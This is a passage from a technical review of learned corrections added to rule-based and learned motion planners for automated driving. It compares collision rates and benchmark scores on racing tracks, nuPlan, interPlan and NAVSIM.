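- a figure-eight road with a crossing in the middle and 14 cars, one of them automated;
- a motorway with a slip road, where 10% of the cars on the main road were automated.

The other cars followed the IDM with small random variations in acceleration. The base controller had already reduced stop-and-go waves in field experiments with real cars. It aims for the recent average speed, goes slightly faster when the gap ahead is large, and matches the speed of the car in front when the gap is smaller than a set safety distance.

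Traffic flowed faster with the corrected controller than with three reinforcement learning methods that had no base controller. On the motorway, the average speed of all vehicles was 17.4 m/s, compared with 14.7 to 16.5 m/s for the other methods. On the figure-eight road, it was 6.4 m/s, compared with 1.6 to 2.3 m/s. Removing the base controller from the corrected controller lowered the average speed on the ring road from 4.0 to 3.5 m/s. The main results are averages of three training runs.

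Sheng and colleagues left collision rates out of their results because the rates were low even for methods that handled traffic badly. They attribute this to the 1 m/s² limit on the automated cars' acceleration and braking. Badly trained cars drove slowly and caused congestion, but rarely hit anything. With braking limited to 1 m/s², a car travelling at 17.4 m/s would need about 150 metres to stop, so the result may not carry over to roads where cars have to brake suddenly.

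Their results tables also leave out the base controller without the correction. The group shows that traffic flows more smoothly with the corrected controller than when the IDM drives the automated cars, but the network corrected a different base controller. The study therefore does not show how the correction affected collisions, or how much of the improvement in traffic flow came from it.

### Correcting a learned driver's preferences

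Li, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Residual Q-Learning*, corrected a learned policy instead of a rule-based planner. They wanted to give an already trained policy a new preference without knowing what reward it had originally learned from. Their policy assigns a probability to each possible action, and the correction changes those probabilities:

new probability is proportional to (old probability)^(w/τ) × exp(Q/τ)

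Here w sets the influence of the old policy and τ sets how random the new one is. Q, the learned correction, is an action's value under the old and new goals combined, minus its weighted value under the old goals alone.

Suppose the old policy keeps its lane with a probability of 70%, moves right with 20% and moves left with 10%. Let w and τ both be 1, and let Q be 2 for moving right and 0 for the other actions. The correction multiplies the weight of moving right by e², or 7.4, which raises its probability from 20% to 65%. If another car is alongside and the old policy moves right with a probability of only 0.1%, the same correction raises this to 0.7%, so the dangerous action is still unlikely but seven times as likely as before.

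The group tested the method in highway-env, a simple driving simulator with a three-lane motorway. They added a preference for the rightmost lane to two policies, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating the first. The table shows how often each policy completed the original driving task in 4,000 drives, and its average lane position, where 0 is the leftmost lane and 1 the rightmost.

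| Original policy | Success before correction | Success after | Lane position before | Lane position after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 97.22% | 97.19% | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Imitation learning | 96.04% | 93.00% | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Both corrected policies adopted the new preference. The success rate of the policy trained by reinforcement learning changed by about one drive in 4,000, while the imitation policy's failed drives rose from about 158 to 280. The group does not report collisions separately from other failures, so the extra failures may not all be crashes.

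Li and colleagues point out that a corrected policy depends on the original policy's guidance in situations that the original rarely encountered. This is the measure mismatch that Kakade and Langford described. A car that used to drive across all three lanes now spends nearly all its time in one, where the imitation policy's guidance may be less reliable. To reduce the problem, they suggest including obvious goals such as collision avoidance in the reward for the correction.

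A policy trained from scratch on both goals succeeded in 96.35% of drives. One corrected policy did slightly better and the other did worse, depending on the quality of the original policy.

The same paper includes a parking test where the new goal was to avoid touching the boundaries of the parking spaces. This is close to a test of clearance, because a car that crosses a boundary may scrape the car next to it. For the policy trained by reinforcement learning, the share of attempts that stayed clear of the boundaries rose from 57.6% to 96.1%, while the share that ended in the right space fell from 99.1% to 98.7%.

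The imitation policy started out much worse, parking successfully in only 70.9% of attempts and staying clear of the boundaries in 11.3%. The correction raised these figures to 83.6% and 66.1%. Li and colleagues suggest that the penalty for touching the boundaries helped guide the car into the space. A correction can therefore increase clearance considerably when it is rewarded for clearance and the original policy often leaves too little.

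### How much the base planner leaves to improve

The base planner's own crash rate explains much of the disagreement between these results. Let p be the share of runs in which the base planner crashes. Let f be the share of those crashes that the correction prevents, and h the share of otherwise safe runs in which the correction causes a crash. Then

corrected crash rate = p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × h

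Suppose a correction prevents 90% of the base planner's crashes but causes a crash in one of every 200 runs that would have been safe. Its overall effect depends on the planner to which it is added:

| Base planner's crash rate | Corrected crash rate |
|---|---|
| 25% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 1.0% |
| 0.5% | 0.55% |
| 0% | 0.5% |

This correction would greatly help the first planner and slightly harm the third. If a base planner never crashes, a correction can only match its collision record or make it worse. *RaceMOP*'s overtaking results resemble the first row, and the ordinary correction of the Stanley controller resembles the last.

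The wall crashes in *RaceMOP* offer a partial check, because the same networks corrected the same planner on every track. The base planner hit walls on three of the twelve tracks, and the correction reduced the crash rate on all three. The base planner never hit a wall on the other nine, but the corrected car did on four of them, most often in Mexico City, at 0.13 wall crashes per kilometre.

That pattern fits the formula, but it is based on very few crashes. The base planner's rate of 0.06 per kilometre at Brands Hatch, for example, comes from a single crash, because 60 laps there cover at most 23 kilometres. If a planner crashes once on a track by chance, it will probably do better in the next test even without a correction. In Mexico City, the large variation between the five trained networks suggests one of them caused nearly all the wall crashes. The group believes the networks misread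 one section of that track because they had no map.

Two studies in which a network chooses among actions, rather than adding a correction, show a similar dependence on the base. One of them, *Single-step Options for Adversary Driving* (2019), let the network hand control to a classical planner for one step at a time, in traffic hostile enough to make some collisions unavoidable. The planner alone crashed in 14.2% of runs, compared with 2.1% for the network that could call on it.

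In *A Safe Hierarchical Planning Framework for Complex Driving Scenarios* (2021), a network switched between classical planners, including a slow, cautious one and a fast, aggressive one. Across 100 runs on each of two maps, the cautious planner had the lowest collision rate and the network had the second lowest, but only the network could finish the task on both maps within the 50-second limit. The cautious planner already had few collisions, so learning mainly improved progress.

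Speed also affects the racing comparison. On the training tracks of the 2026 study, the ordinary correction reduced the average race time from 53.9 to 49.8 seconds but raised the collision rate from 0.00 to 0.01 per lap. The reward encouraged speed and penalised crashes, so faster driving could earn a higher reward despite a small risk of crashing. A correction trained to keep the base controller's speed might have avoided these crashes, but the group did not test one.

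A base planner may also crash occasionally even if it has no recorded collisions. The Stanley controller drove 300 laps on the six unseen tracks without a collision. If the laps were independent, its true collision rate could still be as high as 1% per lap. A correction could then lower that rate, but a test of that size could not detect the improvement.

The formula also implies how much testing a correction to a good planner would need. Suppose a base planner crashes in one of every 1,000 trips and a correction prevents half of those crashes. The correction makes the car safer only if it causes fewer than about one new crash per 2,000 otherwise safe trips. To show this with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 6,000 otherwise safe trips in which the correction caused no crash. The *RaceMOP* evaluation, by comparison, used 150 runs per track.

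## Tests of corrected rule-based plans on recorded city driving

The nuPlan benchmark allows a direct test of a learned correction in scenes from real city traffic. In 2023, Dauner and colleagues added a correction to a strong rule-based planner and won that year's nuPlan challenge, but the correction had almost no effect on how the simulated car drove. When they let the correction change the waypoints the car follows, the closed-loop score fell from 92 to 58.

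### How nuPlan scores a planner

nuPlan contains 1,300 hours of driving recorded in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Each test scenario lasts 15 seconds. The planner receives a detailed map, a route and the recorded positions of nearby objects, which the simulator treats as exact. It has to output an eight-second trajectory. For their standard test set, Val14, Dauner and colleagues selected 1,118 scenarios of 14 types.

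The scoring rules appear in a separate document by Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. In a closed-loop test, each scenario gets

scenario score = product of penalties × weighted average of driving measures

The penalties cover at-fault collisions, leaving the road, driving against the traffic and making less than 20% of the human driver's progress. Each penalty factor is 1 if the car avoids the fault and usually 0 if it doesn't. The driving measures are time to collision (weight 5), progress (5), speed-limit compliance (4) and comfort (2). The final score, from 0 to 100, is the average over all scenarios.

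A car that avoids all the penalties but brakes too harshly and makes 90% of the human's progress scores (5 + 4.5 + 4 + 0)/16, or 0.84. If it also hits a traffic cone, the score halves to 0.42, and if it hits another vehicle and is at fault, the score is zero. A car is at fault if it hits something stationary or runs into a moving road user with its front. It is also at fault for a side collision in a junction or while it occupies more than one lane.

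The open-loop score measures how closely each plan matches the human's trajectory three, five and eight seconds ahead. A plan counts as a miss if it is more than 6 metres away at three seconds, 8 metres at five seconds or 16 metres at eight seconds, and a scenario with more than 30% misses scores zero. A plan that is 1.7 m/s slower than the human throughout is 8.5 metres behind after five seconds, which is a miss, so a cautious planner can easily score zero without doing anything dangerous.

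### How PDM-Closed plans

The base planner, PDM-Closed, extends the Intelligent Driver Model. In each planning cycle, it

1. searches the map for a sequence of lanes along the route and extracts their centreline;
2. forecasts the movement of other road users by assuming that each keeps its current speed and direction;
3. generates 15 proposals by running the IDM at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the speed limit, along the centreline and 1 metre to either side of it;
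4. simulates four seconds of each proposal with a copy of nuPlan's tracking controller and vehicle model;
5. scores the simulated drives, picks the best and extends it to eight seconds;
6. replaces the chosen plan with an emergency stop if it expects a collision within two seconds.

For example, if a parked van juts into the lane from the right, the centred and right-hand proposals might stop behind it while the left-hand ones pass. The score rewards progress, so the planner would pick the fastest left-hand proposal that passes safely. According to Le Large and colleagues, the emergency brake works only below 5 m/s and brakes at 4.05 m/s².

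PDM-Closed scored 92 in reactive traffic and 93 in replayed traffic, compared with 77 and 76 for the IDM alone. The best learned replacement in the study scored 72 and 73. PDM-Closed's reactive score fell to 89 without the sideways shifts, to 88 without the range of speeds and to 86 without the forecast.

PDM-Closed chooses among its proposals using a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's closed-loop score. It therefore scores high partly because it was designed around the test, and a correction trained for any other goal is likely to lower that score.

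### Adding a correction after a cut-off time

The corrected version, PDM-Hybrid, uses a cut-off time C:

final waypoint at time t = nominal waypoint, if t ≤ C
final waypoint at time t = nominal waypoint + learned offset, if t > C

A small network with two hidden layers computes the offsets, with no limit on their size. It receives the nominal plan, the next 120 metres of centreline and the car's own motion over the past two seconds. It does not receive the positions of other road users, so it can infer their presence only from the nominal plan. The group trained it by imitation on about 177,000 recorded samples.

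Dauner and colleagues tested four cut-off times on Val14. The table also includes PDM-Open, a similar network that outputs the whole trajectory without a base planner.

| Planner | Reactive closed-loop score | Open-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, no correction | 92 | 42 |
| Correction to every waypoint | 58 | 87 |
| Correction beyond 2 seconds | 92 | 84 |
| Correction beyond 2.5 seconds | 92 | 84 |
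| Correction beyond 3 seconds | 92 | 72 |
| PDM-Open, learned replacement | 54 | 86 |

With a cut-off of two seconds, the correction doubles the open-loop score and leaves the closed-loop score unchanged. The closed-loop score stays the same because nuPlan's tracking controller uses only the first two seconds of a trajectory to choose steering and acceleration. Later waypoints don't affect how the car drives, and the planner produces a new plan long before the car would reach them. Dauner and colleagues state that the hybrid gains open-loop accuracy "while executing identical driving maneuvers".

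The open-loop test compares points one second apart, so cut-offs of 2 and 2.5 seconds give the same score. Both leave only the points at one and two seconds uncorrected. A cut-off of three seconds also leaves the point at three seconds uncorrected, and the score drops.

In later results, the correction again makes little difference to the driving. Le Large and colleagues list scores of 92.12 without it and 92.11 with it in reactive traffic, and 92.84 and 92.77 in replayed traffic. One scenario dropping from a perfect score to zero would change the average by 0.09, so both differences are smaller than the effect of one failed scenario. Peng and colleagues tested the two planners in difficult scenes with traffic driven by a learned model and reported scores of 67.33 and 67.44.

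The correction mattered in the nuPlan challenge because planners were ranked by the average of their two closed-loop scores and their open-loop score. On Val14, that average is 76 for PDM-Closed and 90 for PDM-Hybrid. The winning entry was an earlier version of PDM-Hybrid with a different network but the same Val14 scores. It finished ahead of 24 other teams, and the runner-up scored 87.

### Why correcting every waypoint made driving worse

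When the correction applied to every waypoint, the planner scored only four points more than PDM-Open, although its base planner scored 38 points more than PDM-Open. The training method may explain this. Training compares the sum of the nominal plan and the offsets with the human's trajectory, so a network with no limit on its output can cancel the nominal plan and substitute its own prediction of what the human would do. The result is then close to a learned replacement for the rule-based plan. The two planners' open-loop scores, 87 and 86, are also nearly the same.

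Learned replacements trained this way are known to struggle to recover from their own mistakes in closed-loop tests, because the recordings contain only situations that human drivers got into. In one example from Dauner and colleagues, PDM-Open's errors start to compound after half a second, and it eventually drives off the road. Information about the car's recent motion can make this worse. Adding it to a version of PDM-Open without the centreline raised the open-loop score from 69 to 72 but cut the reactive score from 51 to 38.

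Because the offsets come after the emergency-brake check, a network with no cut-off can also weaken an emergency stop, even though it has no direct information about the obstacle ahead.

Imitating the human driver more closely would not necessarily solve the problem. A car that exactly replays the human's trajectory scores 94 in replayed traffic but only 80 in reactive traffic, probably because it cannot respond when other cars behave differently from the recording. A correction that reproduced the recorded trajectory exactly would therefore reduce PDM-Closed's reactive score from 92 to 80.

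Human drivers also break rules. In one recording shown in *Plan-R1* (2025), the driver sped, and two planners trained by imitation did the same. A planner fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on driving rules, kept to the limit.

### What happened to collisions

A fall of 34 points could come from crashes, leaving the road or making too little progress. Dauner and colleagues break down the score only for the version with the two-second cut-off. That version scored 98 for avoiding at-fault collisions in both kinds of traffic, which corresponds to at-fault collisions in about 2% of scenarios. The replayed human trajectory scored 99.

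The paper gives no such breakdown for the version that corrects every waypoint, so its collision rate is unknown. Comfort counts for 2 of the 16 weight points in the scoring formula, so uncomfortable driving in every scenario would lower the score by only about 12 points. The rest of the drop must come from something more serious than jerky driving.

Le Large and colleagues counted 25 at-fault collisions for PDM-Closed without a correction in reactive traffic, or 2.2% of scenarios. A rounded score of 98 is consistent with 17 to 27 collisions with other road users, so the published figures show no difference between PDM-Closed and PDM-Hybrid. We would expect no difference, since the correction does not affect how the car drives.

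A change to the hand-written rules did reduce collisions. The group replaced PDM-Closed's emergency-brake check with one that works at all speeds and brakes at 8 m/s². At-fault collisions fell from 25 to 17, with no learning involved. In the full Mosaic system, which uses the same check, 16 collisions remained, and the group inspected each one:

- Ten were unavoidable for any planner. In five of these the car started in or just before a crash, and in the other five the recording contained false or unstable objects.
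- Four resulted from the simple forecast of other vehicles' movement and from errors in the recorded object positions.
- Two were the other vehicle's fault, but the scoring rules blamed the car under test.

If the ten unavoidable collisions are also among PDM-Closed's 25, a correction could prevent at most 15. Even if it prevented all 15, it would raise the total if it caused a collision in more than about 1.4% of the other 1,093 scenarios. Val14 therefore has more scenarios in which a correction could cause a collision than scenarios in which it could prevent one.

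### The missing test of a correction trained on outcomes

The experiment by Dauner and colleagues is strong evidence against one design, an unlimited correction that imitates human trajectories and receives no direct information about traffic. They varied only the cut-off and tested no values between zero and two seconds. Limiting the offsets to 30 centimetres, for example, would have stopped the network from replacing the nominal plan, but the network might still have caused drift over many cycles.

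They also did not use reinforcement learning to train the correction on closed-loop outcomes, so training never exposed the network to the consequences of its own errors. The racing studies did use reinforcement learning, with mixed results.

No later study appears to have tried this on PDM-Closed. Le Large and colleagues cite only two examples of learned methods that refine a rule-based trajectory, PDM-Hybrid and a 2023 planner that uses reinforcement learning to improve a model predictive controller. Guan and Li's gated correction reduced safety incidents on nuPlan, but it corrected a learned planner rather than a rule-based one.

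Other researchers have kept PDM-Closed but used learning differently. The system in *LLM-Assist* (2024), for example, calls a language model only when PDM-Closed's best proposal gets a low predicted score. This check resembles a gate, but the language model helps produce a new plan instead of adding a small offset to the old one.

### How the base planner does in harder scenes

Val14 consists mostly of ordinary driving, so PDM-Closed's score of 92 does not show that it can handle almost any traffic. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) found 51 Val14 scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. Twenty were simulation failures, such as a car that started off the road, and eight involved unrealistically dangerous behaviour by the simulated traffic. None of the 51 required the planner to change lanes while interacting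 with other cars.

The group then created interPlan, a set of 80 harder scenarios, by adding obstacles, pedestrians, traffic or new destinations to nuPlan scenes. PDM-Closed's score fell to 42, still the best of the existing planners they tested:

| Situation | PDM-Closed's score |
|---|---|
| Edging around a parked vehicle | 74 |
| Changing lanes (three traffic densities) | 62 |
| Pedestrians stepping into the road | 48 |
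| Construction zone | 18 |
| Overtaking through the oncoming lane | 9 |
| Accident site | 0 |

Much of this drop occurs because the car fails to make progress. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, and a car that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores zero on interPlan. In the 30 lane-change scenarios, PDM-Closed had no collisions but never reached the required lane. A small correction could not fix this, because moving to the next lane takes a sideways shift of about 3.5 metres. PDM-Hybrid also scores 42.

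In the pedestrian scenarios, the plain IDM scored 66, well above PDM-Closed. Hallgarten and colleagues explain that PDM-Closed looks only two seconds ahead when it evaluates speeds. In two scenarios, a collision was already unavoidable once the pedestrian came within that horizon. In another, the car swerved past the pedestrians at high speed although it could have stopped. A correction that braked earlier might help in such scenes, but PDM-Hybrid's network could not learn this directly because it does not receive pedestrians' positions.

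The same group also used a language model to choose manoeuvres such as merging or overtaking, which PDM-Closed then carried out. The best version raised the interPlan score from 42 to 53 and reached the required lane in 43% of the lane-change scenarios. However, its collision-avoidance score in those scenarios was 87, equivalent to about four crashes in 30 attempts, whereas the more cautious PDM-Closed scored 100 on its own.

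Some difficult benchmarks may exaggerate PDM-Closed's weaknesses. *RAD-LAD* (2026) argues that these benchmarks partly reflect the limits of PDM-Closed's design, and presents a newer rule-based planner that outperforms it. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) notes that the designers of Test14-hard, another common nuPlan test set, deliberately chose scenarios that are hard for PDM-Closed. A different planner can do better on such a set simply by having different weaknesses.

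Planners' scores also depend on how the simulated traffic is driven. On Test14-hard, Peng and colleagues found that the rule-based PDM-Closed scored 75.19 when IDM controlled the other cars, ahead of the learned DiffusionPlanner at 68.83. When their learned model drove the traffic instead, PDM-Closed fell to 67.33 and DiffusionPlanner rose to 75.70. The rule-based planner's advantage in these scenes therefore depended on traffic that followed similar rules.

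### Switching plans and adding proposals

*SAH-Drive* (Fan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) combines PDM-Closed with another diffusion-based planner. The system scores the best plan from each planner. If only one plan is poor, it uses the other, and if both are poor, it uses the diffusion-based planner to look for a way out of the situation. If both are acceptable, it chooses between them using a running record of how well each planner has done. It returns to PDM-Closed after a series of excellent scores.

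The system does not always execute the learned plan as it stands. To make it less aggressive, the group blends it with PDM-Closed's best proposal:

blended plan = nominal plan + w × (learned plan − nominal plan)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and increases with the learned plan's score relative to the nominal plan's. The blended plan has the form of a correction, but without a fixed bound. Blending is also risky when one plan passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, because their average may run straight into it. The group's experiments compare the switching rules and the two planners, but do not isolate the effect of blending.

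SAH-Drive scored 64 on interPlan, 22 points more than PDM-Closed. Most of the gain came from scenes where PDM-Closed gets stuck. The overtaking score rose from 9 to 78 and the construction-zone score from 18 to 72, while the pedestrian score hardly changed, at 47 compared with 48. SAH-Drive did worse than PDM-Closed on Val14, but Fan and colleagues do not report collision rates, so the cause is unclear.

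*Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a better rule-based planner can achieve the same gain. Its planner, SPDM, keeps PDM-Closed's scoring method but adds proposals that move into other lanes along the route. With 60 proposals, SPDM also scored 64 on interPlan. Giving PDM-Closed 60 proposals of the old kind raised its score by only about one point, so most of SPDM's gain came from the new manoeuvres.

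| Planner | Role of the learned part | Val14, reactive | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | None | 92 | 42 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Corrects waypoints that the car never executes | 92 | 42 |
| SAH-Drive | Supplies plans for switching and blending | 90 | 64 |
| SPDM, 60 proposals | None | 92 | 64 |
| Mosaic | Supplies plans for a separate module to choose from | 94 | 54 |

Distelzweig and colleagues also tested whether better forecasts of other road users would improve PDM-Closed. In replayed traffic, perfect forecasts raised its score only from 92.84 to 93.80, although removing the forecasts cut it to 41.07. When they replaced the rule-based proposals with 15 from learned planners and kept the same scoring method, the results were usually much worse. On Val14, the available proposals limited performance more than the accuracy of the forecasts did. A small correction to an existing proposal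 cannot supply a manoeuvre that is missing from the set.

### Learned planners without a rule-based plan

In 2023, the best rule-based planner was about 20 points ahead of the learned replacements in the same study. That gap had closed by 2025, when a planner trained by reinforcement learning in *CaRL* scored 93.87 in replayed traffic and 93.12 in reactive traffic, slightly ahead of PDM-Closed in both. A high score on nuPlan therefore no longer requires a rule-based plan, but these totals are not enough to tell which planner crashes less.

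Rules still help when they are applied to the output of a learned planner. In the comparison by Le Large and colleagues, the learned planner from *FlowDrive* (2025) scored 85 in reactive traffic on its own and 93 with added guidance and a final selection step.

The most informative results on collisions come from *CorrectionPlanner* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a learned planner that revises its own decisions. It divides driving into half-second movements from a list of 1,024. The planner proposes a movement, and a second network estimates whether it will lead to a collision in the next few seconds. If it predicts a collision, the planner proposes another movement, taking the rejected ones into account, until no collision is predicted or it reaches a fixed number of attempts.

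This planner replaces one movement with another and has no rule-based plan to fall back on, so it is not a correction in the sense of PDM-Hybrid. But the group did run the same trained planner with its revisions switched on and off, and compared imitation with reinforcement learning. These are the nuPlan results:

| Training | Revises unsafe movements? | Collision rate | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
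| Imitation | No | 2.63% | 92.3% |
| Imitation | Yes | 2.58% | 92.2% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with revisions | Switched off | 2.45% | 92.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with revisions | Yes | 2.04% | 91.5% |

Revisions learned by imitation alone barely changed the collision rate. After reinforcement learning in simulated traffic, they reduced it by about a sixth. That is only about five fewer collisions in Val14's 1,118 scenarios, which could be due to chance. However, a separate test on recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo showed a larger reduction, from 2.20% to 1.68%. Choosing again at random after a rejected movement helped less, which suggests the planner had learned something from the rejected proposals.

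The result supports training on outcomes but does not show that the same training would improve a rule-based planner. With revisions, Guo and colleagues' planner had a collision rate close to PDM-Closed's 2.2%, although the two rates were measured in different kinds of simulated traffic.

The revisions also slowed the car, especially when the second network was set to raise alarms more readily. On the Waymo recordings, a more sensitive setting reduced collisions further, to 1.47%, but progress fell from 94% to 78%. About four in five of its alarms were false, so the car often gave way unnecessarily.

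## Corrections inside planners trained from sensor data

PDM-Closed gets exact object positions from the nuPlan simulator. A planner trained from sensor data works from camera images and sometimes lidar, and it usually has no rule-based plan to correct. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups still built such planners to add a learned correction to a nominal plan. The nominal plan came from either simple physics, such as holding the current speed, or a trained network.

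The safety argument assumes that the nominal plan already avoids collisions, so it matters which plan is being corrected. A plan that only continues the car's present motion ignores obstacles, and a network's plan is only as safe as the network. The corrections raised overall benchmark scores, mainly by keeping cars on the road and improving progress, but their effect on collisions was mostly small and sometimes harmful.

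### How NAVSIM scores a single plan

Most of these results come from NAVSIM, which uses scenes from the nuPlan recordings. As *NAVSIM* (2024) describes, the planner receives sensor data, the car's speed and acceleration, and an instruction to go left, straight or right. It outputs one four-second trajectory. A simulated car follows this trajectory while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, and the planner cannot replan during those four seconds.

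Each scene gets

scene score = collision score × road compliance × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort)/12

As in nuPlan, a scene scores zero if the car leaves the road or has an at-fault crash with another road user, and hitting a static object halves the score. Progress is measured relative to what PDM-Closed could safely achieve in the same scene. Researchers average each measure over about 12,000 test scenes and multiply by 100.

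*S2Planner* (2026) warns against putting these averages into the formula. For TransFuser, a learned planner that combines camera and lidar data, this would give 80.1 instead of its actual score of 84.0. The result is lower because the averages count each failure separately, even when a single plan fails on several measures and scores zero only once.

The designers of NAVSIM removed scenes in which a car could score well by holding its speed and direction. *Driving on Registers* (2026) adds a result for PDM-Closed, which allows this comparison:

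| Planner | Collision score | Road compliance | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | 68.0 | 57.8 | 20.6 |
| TransFuser | 97.7 | 92.8 | 84.0 |
| PDM-Closed | 94.6 | 99.8 | 89.1 |
| Recorded human driver | 100 | 100 | 94.8 |

PDM-Closed scores worse than TransFuser on collisions in NAVSIM, probably because it assumes other road users will keep their speed and direction. It normally corrects for wrong forecasts by replanning a tenth of a second later, which NAVSIM does not allow. A NAVSIM collision score is therefore a poor guide to how often a planner would crash if it could replan.

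Small differences between planners' scores also need caution because they may come from chance in training. When the NAVSIM team trained TransFuser three times with different random starting weights, its collision score ranged from 97.7 to 98.0 and its overall score from 83.3 to 84.4.

### The two-stage version

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduces the second version of NAVSIM, which tests what happens after the first plan. It uses synthetic camera views, generated in advance from positions near where a plan might end, and the planner must produce a new plan from each view.

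According to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), the benchmark gives more weight to the scores of follow-up plans that start closer to where the first plan ended. It then multiplies the weighted average of these scores by the first-stage score. Suppose the first plan scores 0.9, and three follow-up plans score 1.0, 0.5 and 0 with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The second-stage score is 0.8, and the total is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

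The second version also scores traffic-light compliance, driving direction and lane keeping. It does not penalise a planner for a fault that the human driver also committed in the same scene. In its hardest test, navhard, other traffic can react to the car.

The new score correlated strongly with closed-loop results across 37 rule-based and 46 learned planners. But it covers only two moments of planning, so it cannot detect an error that builds up over many cycles.

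### Correcting a constant-speed plan

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ResAD*, use a nominal plan that continues the car's present motion:

nominal position at time t = current position + current velocity × t

The network learns the difference between the nominal plan's position and the human driver's. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and its driver brakes at 2 m/s². After half a second, the nominal plan has the car 5 metres ahead, but the driver has covered 4.75 metres, so the target correction is −0.25 metres. After four seconds, the distances are 40 and 24 metres, so the target is −16 metres.

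A 10% error would be 2.5 centimetres at the first of these points and 1.6 metres at the second. If training minimised squared error, the later one would count about 4,000 times as much, although the next half second matters more for avoiding an immediate crash. Zheng and colleagues therefore rescale the corrections:

normalised correction = 2γ × (correction − minimum)/(maximum − minimum) − γ

The minimum and maximum come from the training data, and γ sets the size of the output range. Suppose γ is 1 and the training corrections range from −0.5 to 0.5 metres at half a second and from −32 to 32 metres at four seconds. Both corrections in the example then become −0.5, so equal relative errors count equally.

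This example uses a separate range for each waypoint, as the paper's term "point-wise" suggests, but the paper's formula takes one minimum and maximum for each direction across all time steps. With that formula, the error at four seconds would still be 64 times the error at half a second.

The group tested the method by changing what TransFuser predicts:

| What TransFuser predicts | Collision score | Road compliance | Overall score |
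|---|---|---|---|
| The whole trajectory | 97.7 | 92.8 | 84.0 |
| A correction | 97.7 | 93.5 | 85.2 |
| A normalised correction | 98.0 | 94.2 | 85.6 |

The first version has no base plan to correct, so this compares a correction with a learned replacement. The overall improvement is larger than the variation between the three TransFuser training runs, but the collision improvement is not. In a TransFuser variant that generates its trajectory by diffusion, the collision score rose further, from 97.4 to 98.2.

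In the group's own system, however, the correction increased collisions. It raised road compliance from 94.3 to 96.6 but lowered the collision score from 98.3 to 97.4, equivalent to about 100 more at-fault crashes with road users in 12,000 scenes. Later additions brought the collision score back up to 98.0, still below the original 98.3.

The complete system randomly varies the car's current speed to create 200 nominal plans, corrects each one, and uses a second network to select the best. The system's final collision score therefore depends on the selection as well as the corrections.

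The system performed worse with a more sophisticated base. The supplement to *ResAD* reports a collision score of 98.0 with constant velocity, 97.2 with constant acceleration and 96.6 with constant speed and rate of turn. *ResAD* explains that when the base already includes part of a manoeuvre, the network has more difficulty linking its corrections to the sensor data. Measurements of acceleration and rate of turn are also noisy, and in tests on a real car the errors accumulated along the plan.

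In *ResAD*, the base plan makes learning easier but does not provide a safe plan. If a car is travelling at 10 m/s and a stationary queue begins 30 metres ahead, the base plan puts the car 10 metres into the queue after four seconds. The network must be able to move the last waypoint by more than 10 metres, so whether the car stops depends on the network, as it would if the network produced the whole plan.

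### Correcting a physics-based plan chosen under rules

Wei and AbdAlmageed (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning*, use a base that can turn and brake. Their system, NS-Plan, works as follows:

1. A perception network lists nearby objects, with their distance, speed and time to collision.
2. A language model suggests three to six rules for the scene, each with a manoeuvre and a target speed.
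3. A logic solver resolves conflicts between the rules, putting emergencies first and safety precautions second.
4. A planning network uses the resulting decision to choose acceleration and steering, and a simple vehicle model converts these into a trajectory.
5. The network adds a correction.

The final step is

final trajectory = physics-based trajectory + λ × tanh(correction)

λ is the limit on the correction to each coordinate. Training also penalises large corrections. The penalty weights sideways shifts ten times as heavily as forward ones because a car cannot slide sideways in normal driving.

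The vehicle model makes the nominal plan drivable but not necessarily free of collisions. The solver selects a decision such as "yield" but does not check the waypoints. Because the correction comes last, it can also undo some of what the earlier steps achieved, for instance by moving the car slightly past the point where it should have stopped.

Wei and AbdAlmageed compared NS-Plan with MomAD, a learned planner without a physics-based trajectory, in an open-loop test on 6,019 samples from nuScenes, a dataset of recorded driving. NS-Plan's average collision rate over three seconds was 0.07%, compared with 0.09% for MomAD, a difference of one in 5,000. NS-Plan's rate was higher than MomAD's at one second (0.03% versus 0.01%) and lower at three seconds (0.14% versus 0.22%).

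The improvement was larger on a subset of scenes with turns, where the average rate fell from 0.32% to 0.07%. When the group trained both planners to plan six seconds ahead, the average for the last three seconds fell from 1.46% to 0.65% on the full dataset.

An experiment with parts of the system removed suggests that the correction was not the main reason:

| Version | Average collision rate |
|---|---|
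| MomAD | 0.09% |
| Physics-based trajectory and correction, no rules | 0.11% |
| Rules, no physics-based trajectory | 0.11% |
| Complete NS-Plan | 0.08% |

These figures come from one training run per version, so the differences may be due to chance. The group did not test the physics-based trajectory without its correction, so the correction's effect is unknown. Wei and AbdAlmageed attribute the gain in turning scenes mainly to the rules, which called for something other than keeping the lane about six times as often in those scenes.

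They also ran NS-Plan in closed loop on Bench2Drive's 220 routes, where it successfully completed 21.8%, compared with 18.1% for MomAD, a difference of about eight routes. The language model needs roughly a second per scene, so in this test it ran in the background and updated its rules every 1.5 seconds. They did not report closed-loop collision rates.

### Refining a learned plan

*MomADv2* keeps a learned planner as its base. A second network moves the planned trajectory towards what it predicts a human would do, and the system carries out only part of that move:

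final plan = nominal plan + η × (refined plan − nominal plan)

The learned, bounded factor η limits the fraction of a proposed change that is applied, but it sets no fixed limit on the distance. With η at 0.2, a proposed shift of 50 centimetres becomes 10 centimetres, and one of 5 metres becomes 1 metre.

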